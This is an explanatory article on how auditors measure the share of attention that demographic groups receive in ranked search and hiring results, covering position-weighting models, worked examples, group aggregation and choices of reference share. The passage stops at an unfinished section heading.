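# Measuring how much attention demographic groups receive in ranked results

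## Why the order of a list matters to the groups in it

A ranking system is software that takes a request and returns items in order, with the ones it scores highest at the top. Search engines, online shops, news feeds, recommender systems and the programs employers use to sift job applications all work this way. The items are sometimes people, such as job candidates, and often belong to people, such as landlords, sellers, authors or musicians. Readers look mostly at the top of a list, so its order largely determines who gets seen. Attention-share and exposure metrics measure how that visibility is divided among demographic groups, such as women and men, or younger and older applicants. Computer scientists developed most of these metrics between 2016 and 2019, and auditors use them to check whether a list ranks members of one group lower than members of another.

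The order of a list can affect people's income and opportunities, most obviously in hiring. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) describes exposure as the scarce resource that a ranking allocates, and links it to a job applicant's chance of an interview, an Airbnb host's chance of letting a room and a writer's chance of finding readers. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2021), a book-length survey, adds musicians, whose income depends partly on what a streaming service promotes, and journalists competing for the top of a news page. Even if every candidate is good, only one can be first in a given list, whereas a bank can approve every good loan application it receives.

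### Fairness to whom

Ranking systems can also treat the people who use them unfairly, which researchers consider a separate problem. Consumer fairness concerns the people who search (for example, whether a search engine serves older and younger users equally well), while provider fairness concerns the people whose work or profiles appear in the list. The same person can be in either group. Ekstrand and colleagues give the example of a job seeker, who is a consumer when browsing vacancies and a provider when a recruiter searches for candidates, perhaps on the same website. Improving one searcher's results takes nothing from other searchers, but moving one candidate up a list moves another down.

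Attention-share and exposure metrics deal with fairness to providers. They also apply, with little change, when the people in a list aren't selling anything but the list still portrays them. Ekstrand and colleagues call this subject fairness and give the example of an image search for "CEO" that returns too many white men.

### How a system builds its list

Large ranking systems usually work in two stages, because the most accurate models are too slow to run on every item. The retrieval stage uses a fast method to narrow a huge collection to a manageable set. The ranking stage then scores each item in that set with a slower, better model and sorts the items by score. According to *Recommendation systems overview*, a page from Google's machine learning course, YouTube's retrieval stage narrows billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. The scoring model then picks roughly ten items to show.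 A final adjustment often follows, in which the system removes items the user has disliked, moves fresher ones up, or applies a diversity or fairness rule.

The same kind of system ranks people. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the professional network LinkedIn now searches for jobs and people. A retriever scans the whole index for entries close in meaning to the query, and a small language model reorders the top 250. LinkedIn's tool for recruiters already retrieved first and ranked afterwards in 2019, when *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) reported that it drew matches from hundreds of millions of candidates and then ranked them in several passes.

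The division between retrieval and ranking matters for measuring fairness because a person can lose out at either stage. Zhao and Wei (2026) point out in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment software, that even a perfect ranking model cannot recover a qualified candidate whom the retrieval stage missed. An unusual job title or a badly scanned résumé can cause this. An outside auditor who sees only the finished list can clearly detect losses from ranking but can barely detect losses from retrieval.

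The ranking stage tries to estimate relevance, meaning how well an item meets the need behind the query. The usual rule, the Probability Ranking Principle from the 1970s, orders items from most to least likely to be relevant. Singh and Joachims interpret that probability as the fraction of users who would find the item relevant, so a job applicant with a relevance of 0.77 is one whom 77% of the employers typing that query would find suitable. Nobody observes this number directly, so companies estimate it from human judgements, models that imitate those judgements, or user behaviour. LinkedIn uses all three. A language model, checked against human labels, grades each match from 0 to 4 under a written company policy, and the ranking model learns to predict those grades together with actions such as clicking and applying.

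User behaviour is an unreliable guide to relevance. Zhao and Wei explain that when nobody applies for a job, it may be because the job was unsuitable, nobody was interested, or nobody saw it. A model trained on such records can treat a job's earlier low position as evidence of low relevance.

### Groups, pools and cut-offs

A group is a set of candidates who share an attribute, such as sex, race or age band, or a combination of attributes, as Asian women do. A protected group shares a characteristic that may not be used as grounds for discrimination. *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs* (Yang and Stoyanovich, 2016) lists race, gender and disability status as examples from the United States. Computer scientists, including Singh and Joachims by their own account, often use the term more loosely than lawyers do.

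Sorting people into groups is harder than the definition suggests. Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019) note in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* that résumé search engines typically do not state a candidate's gender or race. An auditor may therefore have to infer it from a name or a photograph. Ekstrand and colleagues advise against automated guessing of gender from names or pictures, because it makes more errors for some people than for others and takes away people's say over their own identity. Any mistakes in this step carry over into every group score.

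The candidate pool is everyone who could have appeared in the list for a given query, and its boundaries are a choice. Geyik and colleagues include everyone who meets the recruiter's search criteria and treat those people as qualified. In their example, the pool has 32,000 men and 48,000 women, while the first 100 results have 20 men and 80 women. Men are therefore 40% of the pool but 20% of the first 100, half their share of the pool. If the pool were instead every member of the site, men could be overrepresented in the same 100 results or much more underrepresented, depending on who the members are.

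The cut-off is the last place in the list that counts, such as the last result on the first page or the last applicant an employer calls for interview. Researchers write *k* for the number of places up to and including the cut-off, and call the results or people in those places the "top-k".

*Fairness in Ranking*, a survey of the field by Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2021), uses an example from university admissions to show the effect of a cut-off. Four men and four women apply, and the admissions officer ranks them by the sum of their school grades and test scores. The top four, three men and one woman, will be interviewed. Replacing the man in fourth place with the woman in fifth gives two of each, which would be enough if the officer wanted only a set of four names. But the interviews take place in ranked order, and men still hold the first two places. The survey therefore also gives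 a version in which the woman in third place moves up to second, so that the balance holds at every step down the list.

### The same people in a different order

That last step matters because of position bias, the tendency of readers to look at and choose items near the top of a list more often, whatever their quality. Sapiezynski and colleagues cite estimates that the first result on Google gets about 30% of all clicks and the first page about 90%. The pattern largely persists when the order of the results is reversed, which is good evidence that clicks depend on a result's place and not just its quality.

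How steeply attention falls down a list depends on the task. Someone looking up a fact may read two or three web results, but might go through dozens of résumés when hiring. Readers may well look at all of a very short list, and then order matters much less. Clicks are only an indirect measure of what people look at. Eye-tracking studies measure this directly, but they are expensive and their results may not apply to other websites.

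Position bias can turn a trivial difference in relevance into a large difference in exposure. Singh and Joachims imagine six applicants for a software engineering job. The three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men above all the women. Under a standard assumption about how attention falls off down a list, the women's average exposure is about 0.39 and the men's about 0.71, on a scale where first place counts as 1. Singh and Joachims describe this as 30% less exposure for the women, though as a proportion of the men's exposure it is nearer 45% less. The gap in average relevance is only 0.03, and they note in a footnote that even this might result from 3% of employers being biased.

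All six applicants are in the list, so counting who was included reveals no problem. Yang and Stoyanovich isolate the effect of order with three lists of ten, each containing five men and five women. They fill each list one place at a time, with a fixed probability that the next person is a woman (0, 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the list), and keep the order within each gender unchanged.

| Chance that the next person is a woman | Order from first place to tenth | Women in first 3 | Women in first 5 | Women in first 10 |
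|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | M M M M M F F F F F | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.3 | M M F M M F M F F F | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | M F M F M F M F M F | 1 | 2 | 5 |

With the cut-off at ten, women hold half the places in all three lists. With the cut-off at five, the lists have different shares of women, and with the cut-off at three, the second and third lists have the same share again. Any single count depends on the choice of cut-off, and it gives the person just above the cut-off the same credit as the person in first place.

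An attention share removes the line, or at least softens it, by giving each place a number for the attention it is assumed to get, larger at the top and smaller further down. Adding up the numbers for the places women hold and dividing by the total for the whole list gives the women's share of the attention. An auditor can then compare that share with a reference, such as the women's share of the candidate pool. In the first list above, the women's attention share is well under half, although they hold exactly half the places. It rises in the second list and again in the third, where it is still slightly below half because a man is ranked directly above every woman.

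### From counting to weighing

Concerns about what search engines show people are older than this literature. Ekstrand and colleagues trace them to work around 2000 on the political and moral values built into search, and to a 2002 metric for how far a search engine's results strayed from an ideal. That early work was mostly about web pages, not demographic groups.

Researchers first studied groups in ranked results by counting their members. Kay and colleagues measured the average representation of women and men in Google image results for the names of occupations. The results were stereotyped, and looking at them strengthened viewers' own stereotypes. Sapiezynski and colleagues object that this kind of average ignores order. Other auditors counted group members among the first few results, which captures whether a result is above the cut-off but otherwise ignores order.

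In 2016, Yang and Stoyanovich proposed measures that compare the protected group's share of the first 10 places with its share of the whole ranking, do the same for the first 20, the first 30 and so on, and add up the differences, giving less weight to the later ones. FA*IR (2017), by Zehlike, Bonchi and colleagues, turned a similar idea into a test and a re-ranking algorithm. At each length of the list, the test calculates the probability of so few protected candidates appearing if chance had filled the places at a set rate. If that probability is too low at any length, the list counts as unfair. Sapiezynski and colleagues point out that two lists with at least the minimum number of protected candidates at every length get the same verdict, even if one of them places the protected group higher.

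In 2018 the emphasis moved from representation to how a system distributes exposure. Singh and Joachims worked out how to compute the most useful ranking that still meets a chosen fairness rule, including rules that link a group's exposure to its relevance. Biega and colleagues independently proposed that the attention each individual receives, totalled over a series of rankings, should be proportional to relevance. In 2019 Sapiezynski and colleagues proposed the attention share. They weighted each position directly instead of checking the list at successive lengths, and let the auditor choose how fast attention falls down the list. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020), by Raj and colleagues, named this measure Attention-Weighted Rank Fairness.

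Some definitions of fairness in ranking still rely on counting. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) defines statistical parity, meaning equal treatment of groups regardless of merit, as an equal fraction of each group reaching the top places. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), on the software that employers use to handle applications, argues that matching candidates to jobs produces an ordered shortlist, so definitions of fairness designed for yes-or-no decisions fit it poorly. Which approach is right depends on how the list is used. A count may be enough if everyone above the cut-off gets the same interview, but it can miss most of the harm if a recruiter starts at the top and stops on finding someone good enough.

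## How a place in the list is turned into an amount of attention

To calculate an attention share, an auditor first has to decide how much attention each place gets. Auditors usually do this with a weighting model, a formula that converts a rank (1 for the top place) into a position weight. Each formula fits a particular kind of reader, one who skims, gives up at some point or stops at the first good result, so choosing a formula means guessing how people read the list.

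An attention share depends only on the relative size of the weights, so auditors normalise them by dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights. The result is the fraction of the list's total attention that the place receives. With equal weights, every place in a list of ten gets 10%. Equal weights fit a reader who looks at every result with the same care. Sapiezynski and colleagues suggest them for very short lists, citing the psychologists' rule of thumb that people can hold about seven things in mind at once.

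The table gives the normalised weights for ten places under equal weights and three other models.

| Place | Equal | Logarithmic | Geometric, stopping probability 0.3 | Logarithmic, zero after place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 22.0% | 30.9% | 33.9% |
| 2 | 10% | 13.9% | 21.6% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 10% | 11.0% | 15.1% | 17.0% |
| 4 | 10% | 9.5% | 10.6% | 14.6% |
| 5 | 10% | 8.5% | 7.4% | 13.1% |
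| 6 | 10% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 0 |
| 7 | 10% | 7.3% | 3.6% | 0 |
| 8 | 10% | 6.9% | 2.5% | 0 |
| 9 | 10% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 6.4% | 1.2% | 0 |

### Logarithmic weights

The logarithmic model gives rank *i* the weight 1 / log₂(1 + *i*). First place gets 1, second 0.63, third 0.5 and tenth 0.29. The weights for ten places add up to 4.54, so first place in a list of ten gets 22% of the attention. The formula comes from discounted cumulative gain, a standard score for search quality that adds up the relevance of the results, reducing each one according to its rank. Singh and Joachims used the same weights, without normalising them, for their six job applicants.

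This model assumes that a reader's attention falls quickly over the first few results and then hardly at all. The formula has no parameter to set, and the base of the logarithm cancels out when the weights are normalised.

Papers that use "logarithmic" weights don't always use the same ones. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* gives the formula as 1 / log₂ max(*i*, 2), so first and second place both get a weight of 1. In a list of ten, each would get 19% of the total attention, and swapping a man in first place with a woman in second would not change the amount measured for either group.

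### Readers who may stop after any result

In the geometric model, a reader goes down the list and, after each result, either stops with a fixed probability γ, the stopping probability, or moves on to the next. The weight of rank *i* is γ(1 − γ)^(*i* − 1), the probability that the reader stops there. With γ = 0.3, 30% of readers stop at the first result, 21% at the second (0.7 × 0.3) and 14.7% at the third. About 97% have stopped by the tenth, so in a list of ten, dividing each weight by 0.97 makes the weights sum to 1 and raises the first from 30% to 31%. In a long list, readers look at 1/γ results on average, which is a little over three here.

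The weights could count the readers who look at each place instead of those who stop there. All readers look at the first result, 70% at the second and 49% at the third. These numbers are the stopping probabilities divided by 0.3, so they give the same shares after normalising.

Rank-biased precision, another search-quality score, assumes the same reader behaviour but specifies the probability of continuing, called patience, instead of the probability of stopping. A patience of 0.7 therefore gives the same normalised weights as a stopping probability of 0.3. The two are easy to mix up because *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* writes both as γ. Entering 0.3 as the patience by mistake gives first place 70% of the attention instead of 31%.

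The model's weakness is its assumption that a reader is equally likely to stop at every result, regardless of how many they have already read or where the page ends. The weights also shrink fast. With a stopping probability γ of 0.3, the twentieth place gets about 0.03% of the attention, so a candidate there is treated as almost invisible, much like one at place 200. That may be right for web search, but it is a poor description of a recruiter who has plenty of time and a vacancy that is hard to fill. A smaller γ makes the weights shrink more slowly.

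### Readers who stop once they are satisfied

In the cascade model, whether the reader continues depends on what they have just read. The weight of rank *i* is γ^(*i* − 1) × (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sᵢ₋₁), where γ is again the reader's patience and each s is the probability that the item at that rank satisfies the reader, which depends on the item's relevance. The reader reaches a rank only if no item above it satisfied them and they haven't run out of patience.

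Singh and Joachims' six applicants show how strongly this can concentrate attention. Suppose employers have unlimited patience and stop at the first applicant they find suitable. The first man has a relevance of 0.80, so 80% of employers stop with him. Of the remaining 20%, 79% stop with the second man, and 78% of those still left stop with the third. Only about 0.9% of employers get as far as the first woman, in fourth place. After normalising, she has about 0.7% of the attention, against 13% under logarithmic weights. (The calculation assumes that an employer who rejects one applicant is as likely as any other to accept the next.)

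In this model, the weight of a place depends on who is ranked above it. If no employer wanted the first candidate, second place would get as much weight as first. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* points out that relevance therefore affects the exposure scores even when an auditor only wants to compare a group's exposure with its share of the candidate pool. The auditor also needs a relevance estimate for every candidate, and any bias in those estimates carries over into the weights. The model fits a search for one good answer better than an employer's search for a shortlist of ten.

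### Weights that end at a cut-off

An auditor can combine any of these models with a cut-off by setting every weight after place *k* to zero and normalising again. Ending the logarithmic weights at place 5 raises the first place's share from 22% to 34%. The top-k share, which counts who is in the first *k* places, is itself a weighting model with equal weights and a cut-off.

A cut-off fits a reader who looks at only one page of results, or an employer who interviews exactly *k* people. Its drawback is the sudden drop. In the last column of the table, fifth place gets 13% and sixth gets nothing, a larger difference than between second place and fifth. The drop is realistic if the page ends there, but if the auditor has guessed the cut-off, the score of a person near it depends heavily on the guess.

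### The dispute over logarithmic weights

Sapiezynski and colleagues object that logarithmic weights fall too slowly. In a list of 1,000 results, first place weighs only about ten times as much as last place, and the last ten results together weigh as much as the first. The first ten places would hold less than 4% of the attention, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate that Google's first page gets about 90% of clicks. Under the geometric model with a stopping probability of 0.3, the first ten would hold 97%. They also object that a formula without a parameter assumes the same reading behavior from someone looking for a film trailer and someone hiring an employee.

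Logarithmic weights decrease smoothly, so no candidate loses nearly all attention by ranking one place lower. They are also standard, which makes results easier to compare across papers, and they have no parameter that an auditor could adjust until the answer looks right. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* notes that adjustable weights can fit a metric to its application but may make the result sensitive to the values chosen. Logarithmic weights gained some theoretical support in 2013, when Wang and colleagues proved that normalised discounted cumulative gain with this discount can consistently tell which of two substantially different ranking functions is better. But that proof is about the quality of rankings and doesn't show how people read them.

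The objection is much stronger for long lists than for short ones. In a list of ten, first place gets about 3.5 times as much weight as tenth under logarithmic weights, and about 25 times as much under the geometric weights in the table. Either could be right for some readers. Over hundreds of places, logarithmic weights without a cut-off are hard to defend. The choice of weights can change which group appears to be ahead.

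### Measuring what readers do

Researchers can also estimate weights from behaviour. The most direct method is eye tracking, which uses a camera to record where on the screen a person looks. Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva (2025), in *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements*, recorded 47 people as they made 2,776 shopping searches on Google result pages. They used an eye tracker because mouse movements only approximate gaze and people's own reports after a task can be inaccurate.

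Edmonds (2026), in *AllSERP*, worked out which part of the page each glance and click in that dataset landed on. People looked at 99.7% of the advertising carousels at the top of the page, partly because of the carousels' size and position, but the carousels received only 10% of the clicks. People looked at 44% of the "People also ask" boxes but clicked on them only twice in the whole dataset. Whether an auditor should weight places by looks or by clicks depends on the harm in question. Clicks are more closely related to a seller's income, while looks matter more if the concern is how a page portrays a group.

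In Edmonds' data, the click rate for each place also depends on what counts as a place. People clicked the first result that wasn't an advertisement 37% of the time. When advertisements were counted as places too, the top place got 18.5% and the second 23.3%, so the click rate didn't fall steadily down the page. In four-card carousels, the cards got 29%, 22%, 22% and 27% of the clicks from left to right. That is only 159 clicks, but it doesn't support applying weights designed for vertical lists to a horizontal row.

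Click logs are far larger than eye-tracking datasets, but a click depends on both whether the reader looked at a result and whether they found it appealing, and the more appealing results tend to be at the top already. Randomly swapping results can separate the two effects. A website shows two items in their usual order to half of its visitors and in reverse order to the other half. If an item gets 20 clicks per 100 page views in first place and 8 in third, third place gets about 40% as much attention as first, because the item's appeal is the same in both places. The method assumes that readers don't trust an item more just because it is at the top. It also requires control of the website and a willingness to show some visitors a worse list.

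### Result pages with AI summaries

Edmonds' pages date from 2022 and 2023, before Google added AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, to its result pages in 2024. The older click figures, including the 30% for Google's first result, are now out of date.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. On pages with an AI Overview, participants clicked on a search result in 8% of visits and on a source cited in the Overview in about 1%. On pages without one, they clicked on a search result in 15% of visits. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the wording of the query and individual habits, but the study was observational. The researchers collected the result pages in April, after the searches, so some participants may have seen a different page from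 the one in the data.

A randomised experiment gives stronger evidence. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 people to install a browser extension that hid Google's AI summaries from a randomly chosen group for two weeks and moved the other results up to fill the gap. They later estimated that the summaries reduced clicks on unpaid results by 39.8%. The whole effect came from summaries at the top of the page. In those searches, the first result got 0.12 clicks per search with the summary and 0.23 without it.

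The first result took roughly half of the clicks on ranked results in both versions, so normalised weights based on these clicks would barely change, even though the number of clicks fell by about half. A group's share of attention can therefore stay the same while everyone in the list loses a large part of their audience.

Other recent figures suggest that the shape of the curve has changed too. SE Ranking, a company that sells search-marketing software, compared click rates in 2025 and 2026 across 33,553 websites, according to Position Zéro's *Google : le CTR de la première position a chuté de 44 %* (2026). Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Auf Googles Platz 1 sinkt die Klickrate am Desktop auf 2,1 Prozent* that the click rate of the first result fell from 15.9% to 9%, and to 2.1% on desktop computers. Goodwin (2026), in *Google Position 1 CTR fell 44% in 2026*, adds that the rate on mobile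 phones fell by only 3%, and that the second result now has a higher click rate on desktop than the first. If so, every model in the table is wrong for desktop searches on Google, since none of them can give a lower place more attention than a higher one.

Such a large difference between devices might partly reflect how clicks and views are counted. *Google Desktop CTR Fell In Q2 While Mobile Rose, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) describes another comparison of click rates, which covered a period that included the end of a logging error in Search Console, Google's reporting tool for website owners.

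### What outside auditors can use

Outside auditors seldom have this evidence for the system they are auditing, because companies keep their click logs private and only a website's operator can swap its results at random. Google has now added clicks from AI summaries to Search Console, but website owners see figures there only for their own sites, and the click-through rates they have shared range from worse than normal search to better, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*.

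Browser extensions can get around this by letting volunteers share their own browsing. *SearchLog* (2026) presents an extension for laboratory studies that records the ranked results and the text of any AI summary as well as clicks, because people may now read what they need without clicking. Recruiting volunteers is feasible for Google, which almost everyone uses, but much harder for a hiring tool with few paying customers.

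When such data are unavailable, Sapiezynski and colleagues propose choosing the shape of the curve and estimating only its steepness. Under the geometric model, the stopping probability is roughly 1 divided by the average number of results people read, and a small experiment can estimate that average. In their hypothetical example, 16 users read 27 results on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 21 to 33. The stopping probability then lies between about 0.03 and 0.048 (the paper prints the upper limit as 0.47, apparently a misplaced decimal point). This narrows the range of plausible weights considerably if the geometric curve is the right shape for those readers, but the average alone is not enough to check that.

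## How attention is added up for a group and compared with a reference

An auditor who has a position weight for every place still needs to know which group the item in each place belongs to. Sapiezynski and colleagues record this in a membership matrix, a table with one row for each item and one column for each group. If the auditor is certain of everyone's group, each row has a 1 in one column and zeros in the rest. To get a group's attention share, the auditor multiplies each entry in its column by the normalised weight of that item's place and adds up the results. In matrix notation this is *E* = *L*ᵀ*W*, where *L* is the membership matrix, *W* the column of normalised weights and *E* the attention shares, one for each group. The shares add up to 100%.

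Singh and Joachims use mean exposure instead of attention share. They add up the raw weights of a group's members and divide by the number of members, which gives the attention a member gets on average rather than the whole group's share.

### The six applicants, worked through

Singh and Joachims' six job applicants, three men ranked above three women, show both measures at work. The weights are logarithmic.

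| Place | Applicant | Weight | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 1.000 | 30.3% |
| 2 | Man | 0.631 | 19.1% |
| 3 | Man | 0.500 | 15.1% |
| 4 | Woman | 0.431 | 13.0% |
| 5 | Woman | 0.387 | 11.7% |
| 6 | Woman | 0.356 | 10.8% |

The men's weights add up to 2.131 and the women's to 1.174, out of a total of 3.305. The women hold half the places but receive 35.5% of the attention. Dividing each sum by three gives a mean exposure of 0.71 for the men and 0.39 for the women, which is 45% less than the men's.

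Singh and Joachims instead give 30%, which may be an absolute gap, since the two means differ by 0.32 and the two attention shares by 29 percentage points. Another calculation in the paper supports the larger figure. When each group's mean exposure is divided by its average relevance, the men's result is 1.7483 times the women's. If the women had 30% less exposure, that ratio would be about 1.4, because the two groups are almost equally relevant.

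No order of these six people splits the attention exactly in half, because the group with the person in first place gets at least 52.7% even if its other two members come last. More generally, *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages* (2024) notes that a single ranking cannot exactly satisfy most definitions of group fairness, which is one reason to measure exposure over many rankings.

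The near-even order, with a woman first, then three men, then two women, gives the women 52.7% of the attention. But the first woman gets 57% of the women's share, 2.8 times as much as the woman in last place. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) criticizes group comparisons for this reason, since a system can make two groups' exposure more equal while concentrating it on a few people within each group.

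### Averaging over the list or over the pool

If mean exposure is averaged over the group's members in the list, the group's attention share equals its mean exposure times the number of those members, divided by the sum of the weights. For the women, that is 0.391 × 3 ÷ 3.305, or 35.5%. Two groups therefore have equal mean exposure exactly when each group's attention share equals its share of the places.

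Some papers average over the whole candidate pool instead. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2022) divides a group's total exposure by its size in the full population, so everyone the system left out counts as having zero exposure. The two averages are the same if the system ranks the whole pool, as an employer might with a small number of applications. Otherwise, a group can have the higher average by one method and the lower by the other.

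Suppose the six applicants came from a pool of 12 men and 6 women. Averaged over the pool, the men's mean exposure is 2.131 ÷ 12, or 0.18, and the women's is 1.174 ÷ 6, or 0.20. The women's is slightly higher, although every woman in the list ranks below every man. If the pool had 6 men and 12 women, the women's mean exposure would be 72% lower than the men's. Averaged over only the listed applicants, the women's mean exposure is 45% lower in both cases, because that average ignores the applicants who were left out.

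Averaging over the list can also lower a group's mean exposure when another member of the group is added. If a fourth woman is added at the bottom of the list, in seventh place, the women's attention share rises from 35.5% to 41.4%, but their mean exposure falls from 0.39 to 0.38 because she has less exposure than the other three. An auditor who looked only at the mean would conclude that including her had made things worse for women. If the average is taken over the pool instead, it rises, as it should.

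The sum of a group's weights, before any division, depends heavily on how many members the group has. *Query Exposure Prediction for Groups of Documents in Rankings* (2024) considers lists of 100 with logarithmic weights and finds that adding members to a group can raise its exposure much more than moving existing members up. For example, a group in first and fifth places has a total of 1.39. Moving its second member from fifth place to second adds 0.24, while adding a new member in third place adds 0.5. Even a new member in fiftieth place adds 0.18, partly because logarithmic weights fall slowly.

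### Uncertain and partial membership

Sapiezynski and colleagues let each row of the membership matrix be a set of probabilities that add up to 1, instead of only 0s and 1s. They applied this to data from a résumé search engine, where an earlier study had estimated each candidate's gender from their first name. That study counted candidates as male if their probability of being male was above 0.8 and female if it was below 0.2, and dropped the 8% in between. Sapiezynski and colleagues kept everyone and used the probabilities directly.

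If the name of the applicant in fourth place suggested only a 60% chance that the applicant was a woman, 0.6 × 13.0% would be added to the women's share and the rest to the men's, making the women's share 30.3%. This is a weighted average of the two possible true values, 35.5% and 22.5%.

A row can also describe someone who belongs to more than one group, such as a person with parents of different races. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* uses the same vector for partial and uncertain membership. The arithmetic is identical, but a score based on partial membership involves no guesswork. *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations* (2024) applies partial membership to documents. It represents each group by a fixed set of terms and lets one document count towards several groups.

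Some people have no label. An auditor can make "unknown" a group of its own, or leave these people out and rescale the rest. If the man in first place had no recorded gender, the first method would give 35.5% of the attention to women, 34.2% to men and 30.3% to unknown. The second would give women 50.9% of the remaining attention, which should be compared with 60% rather than 50%, because women are now three of the five people with labels. Whichever method an auditor uses, the reference has to treat unlabeled people the same way.

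### Several groups, and groups that overlap

With more than two groups, the matrix gets more columns, but the attention shares are calculated the same way. Mean exposures are harder to compare because there is no longer one obvious pair of groups. *Learning Fair Ranking Policies* compares each group's mean with the mean for all items. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) includes a method that divides the lowest group exposure by the highest and requires the ratio to stay above a threshold. The ratio is 1 when all groups have equal exposure.

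The lowest-to-highest ratio is particularly useful for combinations of attributes. In *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021) split people into subgroups, such as Black women and white men, and calculate the ratio from each subgroup's mean attention. They do this to catch cases where each attribute looks balanced on its own but a combination does not. In their example, equal numbers of men and women pass a test, as do equal numbers of Black and white people, but only Black men and white women pass.

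A ranked list can give similar attention to women and men, and to Black and white people, but much less similar attention to the subgroups these categories form together. Suppose a list ranks eight people, two from each subgroup, in this order: Black man, white woman, white woman, Black man, Black woman, white man, white man, Black woman. With logarithmic weights, women get 46% of the attention and men 54%, while white people get 46% and Black people 54%. The lowest-to-highest ratio is about 0.86 for gender and 0.85 for race, which many auditors would accept. Among the four subgroups the ratio is 0.48, because white men have an average weight of 0.34 and Black men 0.72.

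Ghosh and colleagues warn that statistics for small minorities are often too sparse to show discrimination, and that merging these groups into one "protected" category can also hide the bias. But Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that estimates for small intersecting groups vary so much that standard metrics frequently flag gaps that are only noise. The ratio is especially prone to this because it compares the two most extreme subgroups, which will be more extreme by chance when there are more subgroups.

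The number of groups grows quickly when attributes are combined. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which search systems ranked Wikipedia articles that needed work. The organisers labelled each article by location, gender, occupation, age and several other attributes. Combining all of them produced over 11 million categories, for lists of at most 500 articles. Nearly every category would be empty, so a lowest-to-highest ratio would be zero or undefined. The organisers' metrics used only location and gender.

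The ratio also requires each person to belong to exactly one subgroup. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot handle partial membership and has to divide a continuous attribute such as age into bands.

### Choosing a reference share

An attention share of 35.5% is high or low only relative to a reference. The table compares the six applicants with four references that ignore relevance. The pool of 12 men and 6 women and the workforce figure are both invented.

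| Reference | Women's reference share | Gap | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | −14.5 points | Groups deserve equal visibility whatever their size |
| Share of the list | 50% | −14.5 points | The system chose the right people to list |
| Share of the pool | 33.3% | +2.2 points | The pool is complete, and its members equally deserving |
| Share of the workforce | 25% | +10.5 points | The statistics describe the people the query is about, and the existing workforce is a fair standard |

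Equal shares suit lists meant to portray people rather than choose between them. *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List* uses this reference for gender, on the view that each list should represent the groups equally. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) uses it for systems that retrieve documents for a language model to draw on in its answers. In that paper, standard ranking gave the female group 12.5% of the exposure, and the best re-ranking method gave it 52.3%. How bad 12.5% is depends partly on how many of the available documents belonged to that group, which a 50% reference doesn't account for.

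A small group may be unable to get an equal share of attention. If a list has nine men and one woman, she gets at most 22% of the attention under logarithmic weights, even when she is ranked first. "Equal exposure" can therefore mean equal exposure per member or equal totals for each group. Singh and Joachims mean equal exposure per member, but *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* writes their rule as a ratio of the groups' total exposures, which is perfectly fair only when the totals match. In its book data, about 191,000 books are by women, the protected group, and 2.1 million are outside that group. Recommendations that gave women's books 30% of the attention would fall far short of an equal share but far exceed their 8% share of the collection.

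Sapiezynski and colleagues usually take the group's share of the list itself as the reference. It needs no outside data and isolates the effect of order. But it doesn't test whether the composition of the list is fair, so they say an auditor should first check how the company collects and scores its candidates. Otherwise, a job site that refused to register female software engineers would pass. They cite an earlier audit by Chen and colleagues, who posted two résumés that were identical except for gender and found them next to each other in the results. This reference is also useless when every position has the same weight, because the group's share of attention then equals its share of the list and every list counts as fair.

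Using a group's share of the pool as the reference accounts for people the system left out, but someone has to decide who is in the pool. Sapiezynski and colleagues ran one search on a dating site 672 times and collected 4,407 different profiles. A program that guesses race from photographs classified 13% of them as Black, while Black profiles filled 16% of the places in an average list. The lists clearly overrepresented Black users relative to the 13%, and the researchers suggested that the site might be showing them more often on purpose to make up for fewer clicks. Most of the individual lists could count as fair when compared with the mix of profiles the site actually displayed. The researchers present this as an illustration of the method, not a finding about the site.

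Outside statistics work as a reference when the query describes a large, well-documented occupation. For certified nurses in the United States, Sapiezynski and colleagues cite a ratio of about 9.5 women to each man, so women's reference share would be about 90%. No such figure exists for Android developers with three years' experience in Greenville, Alabama. Available figures describe the current workforce, so they also reflect any employer's past refusal to hire women.

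Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues faced the same difficulty with Wikipedia. Using the current mix of articles as the reference would reward a system for reproducing Wikipedia's gaps, and requiring equality would ignore real differences between topics. They averaged the mix of relevant articles with the world's population (for location) or with equal shares (for gender). If 20% of the relevant biographies were about women, the reference would be 35%, halfway between 20% and an equal share of 50%. This is openly a compromise, and it makes the reference depend on relevance, which raises questions of its own.

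### Expressing the gap as a number

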